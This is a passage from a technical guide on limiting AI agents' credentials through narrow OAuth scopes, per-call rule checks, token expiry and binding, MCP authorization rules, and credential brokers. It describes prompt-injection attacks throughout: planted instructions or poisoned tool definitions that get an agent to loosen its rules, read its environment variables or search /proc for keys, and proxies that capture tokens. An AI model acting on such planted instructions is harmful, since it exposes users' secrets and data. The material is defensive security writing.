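Even where narrow scopes exist, somebody has to pick them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 scopes for Gmail and 84 for Slack in its data, and presents a program that picks them.

MiniScope begins with each service's documentation, which lists the scopes that permit each operation. If everything that one scope permits is also permitted by another, the first is narrower. The program uses these relations to arrange a service's scopes in a hierarchy. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. In symbols, it minimises

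Σ cost(s) · x(s)

where x(s) is 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and every planned call must have at least one chosen scope that permits it. The cost of a scope depends on how many operations it permits.

The simpler method is to choose the narrowest scope for each call and grant them all. This can give the agent more access than it needs when several scopes permit the same call, as happens for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations, because one scope that covers two calls may permit less than the narrowest scopes for each call combined.

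If the plan needs a scope the user hasn't granted, MiniScope prompts the user, who can allow it once, for the session or permanently. The agent never holds the real credential. A separate checker compares every call with the granted scopes and attaches the credential only if those scopes cover the call.

Zhu and colleagues applied the program to the ready-made connections that ChatGPT and Claude offer to popular services. Six of them requested more than their advertised functions needed:

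| Product | Service | Operations the requested scopes permit | Operations under the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT | Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT | Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude | Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude | Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised as read-only, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting mail. Claude's extra Google Drive scope was optional. The makers may have changed the permissions they request since December 2025.

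The researchers also asked language models to choose the scopes. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open-weight models did so in 20% to 34%. Wrong answers were often too broad. For plans that spanned several services, GPT 5's scopes permitted 1.12 times as many operations as necessary, and Qwen 3's permitted 2.19 times as many. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time, so there is little reason to have a model choose the scopes instead.

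MiniScope's weak point is the user, who could develop approval fatigue from its frequent prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Language models wrote all the requests in the study, so the rate for real users could be quite different.

### Coarse scopes and grants with no smallest choice

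MiniScope can only choose from the scopes a service offers. *OAuthHub* (2026) compares the access some well-known apps need from Google with the access they get. The scheduling service Doodle needs to see when a user is free and create events, but its permissions also let it download the user's calendars, with titles and descriptions, and edit existing events. The Canvas teaching platform only needs to see files in Google Drive so that students can attach them, but it can also edit and delete them. According to *OAuthHub*, Doodle has this extra access partly because Google offers no scope that is narrow enough.

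Xu found that for many tasks, two or more grants are each sufficient, and none contains another. To read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, a program can use a scope that permits 286 operations across 10 services, including operations that write data. It can also use a read-only scope that permits 565 operations across 27 services. The first is safer against snooping and the second against tampering. A solver that counts operations, as MiniScope does, would pick the first and give the agent write access it doesn't need.

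Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks Xu generated for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, had no single smallest grant. For Google, the share was 3.2%. Xu built the tasks from the companies' own tables, so the rates don't measure how often a working agent would face this problem.

Microsoft's privilege levels, which run from 1 to 4, are of limited help in choosing a permission. Two permissions that allow a program to list and create OAuth grants both have level 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other reaches 11.

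Xu also had six recent models choose from ready-made lists of grants. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, doing much better than the models in Zhu and colleagues' test, which had to assemble the scopes themselves. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as the number of write operations. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. In the BigQuery case, the team could then decide whether it worries more about the agent reading too much or changing something.

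### Checking each call

When a service's scopes are too coarse, the team can add its own rules to check calls before they reach the service. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the common agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has, but by default don't check whether a particular call is authorised.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of rules that cover both a tool's name and its arguments. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to one named person. The system blocks any call that matches no rule, however persuasive the text that led the model to make it.

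Writing such rules for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. For example, if the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model can limit messages to that name. Malicious text in the agent's data could cause the model to loosen the rules, so a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, compares each new set of rules with the old one. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, a person or a setting chosen in advance must approve it.

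Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks as before. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the system automatically approved every change that loosened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When people reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, a much lighter burden than MiniScope's prompts, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

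Progent has a gap when an attack targets the tool configuration. The model that drafts the first rules reads the list of available tools, and Shi and colleagues treat everything it reads at that stage as trustworthy. A poisoned tool definition could lead the model to allow the malicious call from the start, when there are no earlier rules to compare with. AgentDojo doesn't test this, because its attacks arrive in tool results. A team that uses Progent should pin its tool definitions first, or write the rules for sensitive tools by hand.

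*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that is stricter about when a coding agent's permissions are set. It fixes an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository. If the agent hands part of the work to a helper agent, the helper's permissions must stay within that limit.

The benefit of such rules also depends on the model. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a similar checkpoint with two 2026 models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. None of the 20 attacks on each model succeeded, even without a defence. A strict list of permitted payments reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The checkpoint also stopped seven calls the attacker wanted, and twenty cases of one type of attack are too few to dismiss it. But the results show why attack success rate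 alone is a poor basis for choosing a system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, finds no agreed way to evaluate these systems and recommends also measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users.

### Several narrow tokens in one agent

A team can narrow every credential in the inventory and still leave an agent with a dangerous combination. Permissions to read the orders table and to create tickets are each modest, but an agent with both can copy customers' names into a ticket, where the company that runs the tracker can read them. Neither service would receive a request that exceeds the permissions it granted.

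The problem also arises between agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions an organisation grants to separate agents may combine across departments. If one agent can read the payroll and write to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and send email, together they can email out the payroll.

The inventory's columns should therefore be read together for each agent, to find pairs of credentials where one can read something confidential and the other can send data out. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes rules that forbid particular combinations, in addition to limiting each role's permissions and choosing permissions for each task. The developer could get much the same effect by using one session for the database and another for the tracker, as long as neither session can reach the other's credentials. This would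 be less convenient, since no single session could both look up a failed order and file a ticket about it.

### Harm within a permitted scope

Some attacks use only the permissions the agent was legitimately given. Zhu and colleagues exclude these attacks from MiniScope's guarantees. An attacker may get the agent to use a different tool that the same scope permits, or the same tool with different arguments. If the developer lets the agent delete one outdated calendar event, the scope probably lets it delete her other events too.

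Rules on arguments help when the team knows the right values in advance, so they help less with the shop's query_orders tool, which takes any database query as text. Even if the agent's account can only read the orders table, the same permission lets it count yesterday's failed orders and list every customer's address. Limiting the account to a view without the addresses would prevent the second query. So would replacing the tool with one that returns only a daily count, but the developer would then need another tool as soon as she asked why the orders had failed.

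## Shortening a token's life and tying it to its holder and service

Narrow permissions don't limit how long a thief can use them. Even if the shop's database account could read only one view of the orders table, someone who had copied its password could keep reading that view for years, because the password never expires. Short-lived credentials shorten this period. OAuth can also restrict the use of a stolen token, either by limiting it to one service or by requiring whoever presents it to prove possession of a private key.

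### How much expiry limits a theft

If the developer had given her code-host key a life of 90 days instead of a year, a thief who copied it on day 10 could still use it for 80 days. The ticket tracker's access token lasts an hour, so a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average and 60 at most.

Day 10 is early in the key's 90-day life. A key stolen at a random moment has 45 days left on average, which is still 2,160 times the 30-minute average for a one-hour token. The average time left is half the credential's life, so halving that life also halves the average time a thief has.

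The owner can cut off the thief's access sooner by revoking the credential. If she notices the theft and revokes it after two days, the thief has access for two days instead of 80. But she may not notice at all, because in several of the attacks described earlier, the user's task finished without any warning.

Expiry also doesn't prevent damage before the token expires. A program can easily download every ticket in half an hour. A short life helps most when the thief finds the token late, for example in a log file from last month. By then the access token has expired, but a static key in the same log may still work.

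### Refresh tokens and repeated capture

A stolen refresh token removes most of this gain, because the thief can use it to get a new access token every hour. The tracker's refresh token expires only after long disuse, so a thief can keep it working by renewing once a week.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients, which are programs, such as a coding agent on a laptop, that have no secret of their own to identify themselves with. Under rotation, each refresh token works once. When a client uses it, the server cancels it and returns a new refresh token with the new access token. If someone presents the old one again, two parties must have had it. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it usually cancels the newest refresh token too and makes the user sign in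 again.

Suppose a thief copies the developer's refresh token at 10:20 and uses it at 10:30. When the developer's client presents the same token at 11:00, the authorization server cancels the whole series. The thief's last access token may still work until 11:30, an hour after the first use, because some services check only a token's contents and not whether it has been revoked. But if the developer closes her laptop at 10:25 and goes on holiday for two weeks, nobody presents the old token, and the thief can renew every hour, 336 times, without causing the server to cancel the series.

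Rotating refresh tokens doesn't protect against redirection. The client sends its refresh token to the authorization server, so a proxy at the tool server's address normally never receives it. The proxy doesn't need the refresh token, because the client sends the proxy each new access token. If the developer uses the tracker for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, the thief gets about 160 hours of access a month from tokens that each last one hour. The authorization server detects nothing unusual, since only the real client uses the refresh token. Revocation doesn't help either until someone corrects the address, as in Mitiga's demonstration against Atlassian.

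### Salesloft Drift

A theft in August 2025 shows the harm stolen tokens can do while they keep working. Salesloft makes sales software, including an AI chat agent called Drift, which many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. In a report for Google, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that a thief used Drift's OAuth tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

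This attack didn't target a tool configuration, and Google's report doesn't give the tokens' lifetimes. But the theft went on for ten days, so either the access tokens lasted more than an hour or the thief had a way to get new ones. Revocation ended the access 12 days after the first known use.

The thief then searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose was to collect credentials. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these credentials. If an employee had pasted a cloud key into a support case, the thief could still use it on 21 August. Larsen and colleagues therefore advise affected companies to search their records for secrets and replace any they find.

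The thief also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not to others at the same company. Narrow permissions limited this part of the theft more than token expiry did.

### Replacing stored keys in automated jobs

An automated job has no user to sign in through a browser, so teams often give it a static key. Workload identity removes the need for that key because the platform that runs the job attests to the job's identity.

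Suppose the shop runs a nightly job on GitHub's build service, in which an agent counts failed orders and saves a report to cloud storage. When the job starts, it requests a signed statement from GitHub that names the repository, branch and workflow. It sends this statement to the cloud provider, where the shop has set a rule about which statements to accept and what they permit. The provider checks the signature and returns a credential that lasts perhaps an hour, so the shop has no long-lived cloud key in its settings for a thief to copy.

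The rule has to be narrow, because if it accepts every branch of the repository, anyone who can push a branch may be able to run a job with the same access. Even then, the credential is available inside the job, so a malicious tool server that the job starts could request or read it. An attacker who steals the credential this way can use it for only an hour, but can steal another the next night if the server is still in the settings.

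### Limiting a token to one service

A token that several services accept is dangerous because each of them can use it at the others. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) is a standard that defines a request parameter called `resource`, which the client uses to name the service where it intends to use the token. The authorization server should then restrict the token's audience to that service. With this restriction, a dishonest tracker couldn't use the developer's tracker token at the shop's document store, even if both services used the same authorization server.

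A client can request a token for several services at once, but Campbell and colleagues encourage it to name only one. A token with two scopes for two services permits both scopes at both services. The name should also be specific enough to identify the customer when one company hosts tool servers for many customers under a single address. Otherwise, one customer's server could use a token to get at another customer's data.

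The Model Context Protocol's ban on token passthrough follows from the same idea. Suppose the tracker's tool server needs a file from the document store. It may not forward the token it received from the developer's client. It has to act as an OAuth client itself and use a separate token from the document store's authorization server. If tool servers forwarded tokens, the document store would have to accept tokens meant for the tracker, and a stolen tracker token would work there too.

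A malicious tool server will ignore the ban, but the corresponding rule still protects the developer because it requires every tool server to reject tokens issued for any other service.

### A redirected sign-in, step by step

Audience restriction can stop a redirection only if the client, the authorization server and the tool server all implement it correctly. Even then, a thief can still use a stolen token at the service it was meant for. In a redirection, an attacker might change the tracker's address in the developer's client settings to a proxy's address.

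The client already holds an access token for the tracker. If it stores tokens by address, it finds none for the proxy and has to request one. If it stores them under a name such as "tracker", it sends the existing token to the proxy. The attacker can then use that token at the real service, where it passes the audience check. The Model Context Protocol forbids clients from sending a tool server any token that the server's authorization server didn't issue. This rule isn't enough to stop the attack, because the proxy can claim to use the tracker's authorization server.

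A client without a token contacts the proxy, which refuses the request and points to a metadata document. *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (RFC 9728, by Jones, Hunt and Parecki) defines this document, which gives the service's own address and usually its authorization servers and scopes. The client must discard the document if that address differs from the one it contacted. This check stops a proxy that forwards the tracker's real document. Without it, a client might copy the tracker's address from that document into its token request, receive a token that works at the tracker, and send it to the proxy.

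A more careful attacker writes a new document that gives the proxy's address and names the tracker's authorization server. The comparison then succeeds, since the proxy is describing itself correctly. (The comparison may also change. IETF's *Updated PRM Resource Validation* (2026), a draft and not yet a standard, would replace the rule for documents that a client finds through a refused request.)

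The client now opens the tracker's real sign-in page and requests a token, with the proxy's address in the `resource` parameter. The authorization server should refuse, because it doesn't recognise that address. If it instead issues a token restricted to the proxy, the tracker must reject that token when the attacker presents it, so the attack still fails.

The attack succeeds if the authorization server ignores `resource` and issues its ordinary token. RFC 8707 only recommends that authorization servers restrict a token's audience, and the Model Context Protocol's rules provide for this restriction only where the authorization server supports it. McGuinness and Hanson (2026) describe this attack in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* and explain that the client can't detect it because the response doesn't state where the token is valid. The user sees a genuine sign-in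 page, which may not display the address prominently. McGuinness and Hanson propose that the response name the service, so that a client could refuse to send an unconfirmed token. The proposal is an individual draft, and the March 2026 version expired on 2 September.

The proxy's document can also name an authorization server that the attacker runs. In this mix-up attack, that server sends the developer to the tracker's real sign-in page, and the client then sends the resulting one-time code to the attacker. If the attacker can exchange the code, the tracker's authorization server may issue a refresh token as well. To prevent this, the client records which authorization server it chose and rejects a response that names another. But the protocol only recommends that authorization servers include their names in responses. The client accepts a response without a name unless the chosen server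 announced that it would send one. The attacker controls that announcement, so the defence works only if the tracker's authorization server includes its name.

### Requiring proof of a private key

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9449, defines one way to make a token usable only with a particular private key. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. When it requests a token, it uses the private key to sign a short message called a proof, and the authorization server ties the token to the matching public key. The client then signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token.

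When the developer's client contacts the proxy, it signs a proof for the proxy's address. The attacker can forward the token and the proof to the tracker at once, and the tracker should check them as follows:

| Part of the proof | What the client signed | Result at the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The proof, with the client's private key | Valid, and the key matches the token |
| Hash of the access token | The token it sent | Matches |
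| HTTP method | The method it used | Matches |
| Target address | The proxy's address | Doesn't match, so the tracker must reject the request |
| Time of creation | The current time | Recent enough |
| Unique identifier | A new value | Not seen before |

The forwarded request passes five of the six checks and fails only the address check, so a tracker that verifies the signature and the time but skips the address would accept it. If the tracker does check the address, the attacker can't get around it, because changing the address invalidates the signature and signing a new proof requires the private key, which the attacker doesn't have.

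This protection doesn't depend on the `resource` parameter. Even if the authorization server ignored the parameter and issued a token valid at the tracker, the attacker couldn't use that token there. Fett and colleagues consider the protection more robust than audience restriction, which they call "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments".

An incomplete upgrade can still undo this protection, because a service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token, without any proof. A service that supports both kinds must refuse a key-bound token presented this way. The attacker can also try to keep the client from using DPoP at all. A service can announce in its metadata document that it requires DPoP, but an attacker who has redirected the client writes that document and can leave the announcement out. To prevent this, the authorization server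 can record that a client always uses DPoP, and must then reject any token request from that client without a proof.

DPoP gives much less protection against a program on the developer's machine. If the private key is in an ordinary file, a malicious package like the one in Mitiga's demonstration could copy it together with the token. Secure hardware can prevent the copying, but the program could still use the key to sign proofs while the client is running. It could also sign proofs with future timestamps and send them elsewhere for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied. If the service doesn't require one, a prepared proof still stops working when its access token expires, because the proof contains the token's hash. Fett and colleagues therefore advise against long-lived tokens where this value isn't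 required, so a short life is still useful when a token is tied to a key.

RFC 8705 adapts mutual TLS for OAuth. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves, while setting up the encrypted connection, that it holds the private key. The authorization server ties the token to that certificate. If the client is redirected to a proxy, its connection ends there. The proxy has to open its own connection to the tracker and can't prove possession of the client's key, so the tracker should reject the token.

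This protection can fail when a service ends the encrypted connection at a load balancer, as many large ones do, and the load balancer passes the client's certificate to the tool server in a header. The certificate isn't secret, and the attacker has seen it. If the load balancer lets outsiders set that header, the attacker can put the certificate there without having the key.

Mutual TLS can protect the whole message, while a DPoP proof covers only the request's method and address, not the body. But client certificates are awkward for people to use in browsers, as Fett and colleagues note. Mutual TLS is therefore better suited to servers and automated jobs than to the developer's sign-in.

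### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 makes some of these defences mandatory and leaves others to the authorization server.

| Measure | Status in the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Supporting authorization at all | Optional |
| Client names the tool server in both of its requests during sign-in | Required, even if the authorization server doesn't support it |
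| Tool server rejects tokens issued for other services | Required |
| Tool server forwards the client's token to another service | Forbidden |
| Tool server publishes a metadata document, and the client uses it | Required |
| Authorization server issues short-lived access tokens | Recommended, with no maximum given |
| Authorization server rotates refresh tokens for public clients | Required |
| Authorization server names itself in its response | Recommended; the client must check the name if it is there |
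| DPoP or mutual TLS | Not among the standards listed |

The audience rules are older than this revision and, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, have been mandatory since mid-2025. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) list six changes to authorization in the new revision. The most important here is the client's check of the authorization server's name. The maintainers say this check takes little effort and defends against an attack that is more common when one client connects to many servers. They expect a later version to reject responses without a name.

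Another change requires the client program to store the credentials that identify it separately for each authorization server, and it may not use one server's credentials at another. If a tool server starts naming a new authorization server, the client has to register there. This prevents a redirected client from giving its old registration secret to an attacker's authorization server.

The protocol doesn't list DPoP, and a client that follows the protocol exactly can't use DPoP-bound access tokens for its tool calls. The protocol requires clients to send access tokens in a header marked "Bearer", but DPoP has its own marking. A service that supports both markings must reject a DPoP-bound token marked "Bearer".

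DPoP could still protect renewals. RFC 9449 allows an authorization server to tie only the refresh token to the client's key and keep issuing ordinary access tokens. A thief who copied the developer's refresh token without the key couldn't use it to get new access tokens, even while the developer was on holiday, and the tracker's tool server would need no changes. This wouldn't stop a redirection, because the proxy captures access tokens, which aren't tied to the key.

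### How far servers comply

There seems to be no published count of how many working tool servers check a token's audience, or how many authorization servers honour the `resource` parameter. The available evidence is about software kits. The protocol's maintainers score the official kits with conformance tests, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports that the Ruby kit passes all of them for both scored versions of the specification. Clients also take time to catch up. Anthropic was still adding support to its products on the day of the release, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

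A good kit makes compliance easier but doesn't guarantee it. Whether the redirected sign-in succeeds depends largely on the authorization server, which is often part of the company's existing sign-in system and may be older than the protocol. A team should find out how its providers treat the `resource` parameter before relying on audience restriction.

Skverer's survey found that many servers don't use OAuth. For the developer at the online shop, the authorization rules protect only the ticket tracker, because the database server runs locally and the code host's server uses a static key. That key isn't short-lived or bound to a private key, and the client can't set its audience. If her client were redirected to another address, it would send the key there with its first request.

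## Keeping credentials out of tool parameters and the model's context

Anyone who copies the developer's code-host key can use it, so every program that holds it adds risk. The model doesn't need to hold it. In the shop's database tool, the model writes the query and the tool server supplies the password. Some developers, however, build tools that require the model to supply the secret too.

### Why an api_key parameter is a design fault

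Suppose the developer writes a small local tool server that looks up parcels at the shop's delivery company. The company requires an API key, and her first version takes it as a parameter:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def track_parcel(tracking_number: str, api_key: str) -> str:
    """Look up where a parcel is."""
    return carrier.status(tracking_number, api_key)
```

The protocol's Python SDK builds the tool definition from the function's parameters and description. If the API key is one of those parameters, the model has to supply it when calling the tool. Either the developer pastes the key into the chat or the agent searches the developer's files for it, and the model then copies it into the call.

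When the model passes a key as a tool parameter, the key is in the context twice, where the model found it and in the call. The client sends the context to the model provider at each further step and may save the conversation on disk. Any log that records arguments has a copy too. Another tool server may collect the key later, since Pearcy obtained the inputs of earlier tool calls by choosing a parameter's name. Removing the parameter doesn't delete these copies, so the developer also has to replace the key.

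An api_key parameter also makes requests for secrets look normal. If the model has repeatedly supplied a key to track_parcel, a poisoned tool definition that requires another key fits the pattern of the conversation. There seems to be no published measurement of this effect. If none of a team's tools take secrets, the client can block every parameter named like a credential. Even one legitimate tool with an api_key parameter makes that rule unworkable, because the rule would block that tool too.

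The repair moves the key to the server's side:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def track_parcel(tracking_number: str) -> str:
    """Look up where a parcel is."""
    api_key = os.environ["CARRIER_API_KEY"]
    return carrier.status(tracking_number, api_key)
```

The model now supplies only the tracking number, and the delivery company receives the same request as before. The server must also keep the key out of its results and error messages, because the client adds those to the context.

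Parameters whose names don't suggest a secret can also work like credentials. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has had no sessions, so a server that has to remember something, such as a shopping cart, creates an identifier called a handle and receives it back as an ordinary argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read a handle in the conversation can use it, but this is true only if the server doesn't check who sent it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing each handle with the verified user's ID so that another user who copies it can't use it.

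### Where to keep the key instead

The table compares keeping the key in an environment variable with four alternatives, assuming that an attacker has manipulated the agent and that the agent can run shell commands.

| Design | Who can still read the key | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The tool server and usually any program under the same account | Take the key and use it from anywhere |
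| Operating system's keychain | The tool server and any program the keychain admits | Take the key if the keychain admits the agent's commands; otherwise call the tool |
| Argument that the runtime adds | The agent program and the tool's code | Call the tool; take the key if the agent can run code in the same process or account |
| Placeholder replaced on the way out | The proxy that replaces it and the service that receives it | Send any request the key permits to the allowed hosts |
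| Broker that makes the request itself | The broker and the service that receives the request | Request any operation the broker offers |

The order is approximate because the designs protect different things and a team can combine them. For example, a keychain protects the key on disk, while an added argument keeps it out of the model's context.

Storing the key in an environment variable hides it from the model only until the agent looks for it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), on the security of the company's automated agents, points out that a manipulated agent with a shell can search /proc, the part of Linux that exposes details of running processes. Through /proc, a program can normally read the environment variables of other programs running under the same account. Giving the variable only to the parcel server therefore doesn't keep it from an agent that runs under the developer's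 account.

A keychain is the operating system's encrypted store for passwords. If the parcel server fetches its key from the keychain, the key is no longer in a file that someone could commit by mistake or find by searching the project. Operating systems differ in how strictly they check the program requesting a password, and some release an unlocked password to any program the user runs, including a command that the agent starts.

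LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets developers mark a tool parameter for the runtime to fill in. According to LangChain's *InjectedToolArg*, the framework leaves that parameter out of the definition it sends to the model and adds the value when the tool runs. LangChain's example is a user ID in a tool that records people's favourite pets. A user ID isn't secret, but if the model wrote it, a planted instruction could get the model to change someone else's list. If several shops used one parcel tool, the runtime could supply the right shop's key in the same way.

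LangChain also keeps at least some of these values out of logs. A test in its code, reproduced by Supermodel Tools, checks that the hooks developers use for logging receive a tool's ordinary arguments but not the argument added at runtime. The value remains in the agent program's memory, so a tool that lets the model run code inside that program could still expose it.

### Placeholders and brokers

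Anthropic uses placeholders in its Managed Agents service, which runs customers' agents on Anthropic's machines. *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the customer stores a key in a vault, and the agent's sandbox gets an environment variable containing a meaningless placeholder. When a request leaves the sandbox, the service replaces the placeholder with the real key. If the agent prints the variable, only the placeholder enters the context.

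The customer can limit the replacement to listed hosts and to request headers. Without the header limit, the service also replaces placeholders in the request body, which could expose a key at a permitted host. Suppose the agent has a placeholder for the ticket tracker's key, and a planted instruction gets it to create a ticket with the placeholder in the text. The service would insert the real key before sending the request, and anyone who could read the ticket would have the key. Anthropic describes headers alone as the narrower configuration, and most services read their keys from a header anyway.

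Placeholders don't work with every program. Some programs check a key's format when they start and may reject the placeholder. Others, such as Amazon's cloud tools, use the key to calculate a signature instead of sending it, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. A program may also exchange its key for a session token. The service replaces strings only in outgoing requests, so the session token arrives in the sandbox, where the agent can read it. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

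The component that replaces placeholders is a simple credential broker, which holds the secret outside the model's reach and adds it to permitted requests. The agent still composes the rest of each request. A stricter broker accepts only an operation's name and arguments, builds the request itself and returns the answer.

The developer can turn the repaired track_parcel server into such a broker, without changing its code, by moving it to a container or machine that the agent can't enter. A manipulated agent could then look up parcels, but it couldn't use the key for anything else the delivery company offers, such as ordering a collection.

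### Entering a key without showing it to the client

The broker first has to get the key from the user, and if it asks in the chat, the key ends up in the model's context. A server can instead use the Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature to ask the user for information during a tool call. In form mode, the client displays a form and passes the answers to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from using form mode to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Servers must request those through URL mode, which sends the user to a web page.

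If the parcel tool ran on a remote server, URL mode would work as follows:

1. The client calls track_parcel, and the server finds that it has no key for this user.
2. The server answers with a web address and a short explanation instead of a result.
3. The client shows the developer the full address and asks whether to open it. The client may not load the page beforehand.
4. If she agrees, the client opens the page in a browser window that neither the client nor the model can inspect, and she types the key there.
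5. The server stores the key under her verified identity.
6. The client repeats the original call, and the server uses the stored key to look up the parcel.

The client receives confirmation only that the developer agreed to open the page. It repeats the call to check whether she finished. A server can also use URL mode to start an OAuth sign-in at another company. The resulting tokens go to the server, which must never pass them to the client.

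An attacker could misuse the link by sending it to someone else. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* gives an example in which Alice and Bob use the same server. Alice triggers a request and tricks Bob into opening her link. Bob signs in to his own account at the other company, and the server stores his tokens under Alice's name. To prevent this, the server has to check that the person who opens the page is the person whose client made the call, for example by comparing the identity in the browser session with the one in the client's access token.

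These rules work only if the server follows them. A malicious server can still add an API key field to a form or link to a page that imitates a familiar one. The client must show which server sent the request and where the link leads, but the user has to notice that something is wrong. URL mode also doesn't protect the key from the server that requested it.

Many clients don't support URL mode yet. According to an August 2026 comparison in Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, VS Code and OpenAI's Codex do. Claude Code's documentation covers it, but an open bug report describes failures. Cursor's documentation doesn't mention it, and Gemini CLI doesn't support elicitation at all. If a client lacks URL mode, the server can't fall back on a form, but it can have users enter their keys on its website before they connect.

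### How Anthropic and GitHub separate agents from secrets

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first ran Managed Agents in a single container, which held the program that calls the model, the code that Claude wrote, and the credentials. To steal the credentials, an attacker only had to plant an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment variables. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

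Anthropic considered issuing narrower tokens but objected that this relies on assumptions about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. That is a good reason to separate credentials from the agent, but it doesn't justify keeping tokens broad, because a manipulated agent can still use whatever access the broker's tokens provide.

In the current design, Claude's code runs in a sandbox and the program that calls the model runs elsewhere. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the request goes to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and contacts the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the program that calls the model has the credential.

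Anthropic handles Git credentials differently. It uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start, and connects the token to the local copy so that Claude can fetch and push changes without handling it. Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is after that. Git can keep a token in the local copy's settings file, where any command in the sandbox could read it, so a team that adopts this design should check whether the token is there.

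An earlier version of Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warned that anyone with an API key for a workspace could use that workspace's vaults in a new session. A thief with an API key like the one Donenfeld and Vanunu captured might therefore be able to use every service whose credentials are in those vaults, without seeing the credentials.

GitHub built Agentic Workflows for agents that work unattended on its build service, GitHub Actions. In an ordinary job, every process on the machine can read the environment variables and configuration files where secrets are kept. GitHub therefore puts the agent in its own container and surrounds it with three containers that it trusts:

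- A firewall restricts which internet addresses the agent can contact.
- An API proxy holds the model provider's token and adds it to the agent's requests to the model.
- An MCP gateway starts the tool servers and is the only component with access to their credentials.

A coding agent also needs compilers, scripts and other tools from the machine. GitHub gives the agent's container a read-only view of the machine's whole file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This avoids reinstalling every tool, but the agent could still read a secret in any uncovered folder. GitHub describes keeping secrets from agents as a fundamental trade-off between security and utility.

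Docker follows the same principle in its cloud sandboxes, where agents sign in with credentials from a separate secret store rather than from files in the sandbox. Anthropic and GitHub describe their designs in detail, but neither reports a test in which attackers tried to get a secret out.

### When the broker sends the key to the wrong address

A broker can keep a key from the model and still send it to an attacker. Suppose the developer's broker reads the delivery company's address from .mcp.json, so that she can list all her servers in one file. A contributor gets a change to that address merged. The next time the agent looks up a parcel, the broker adds the real key to the request and sends it to the attacker's address. This is the same redirection attack as before, except that the broker, rather than the client, sends the key to the changed address.

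To avoid sending a key to an unapproved address, the broker has to store the permitted address with the key, compare every request with that record, and refuse to add the key if they differ. The record must be stored where neither the agent nor the repository can change it.

| Where the permitted address is | Who can change it | What a redirected request contains |
|---|---|---|
| A settings file in the repository | Any contributor whose change gets merged | The real key |
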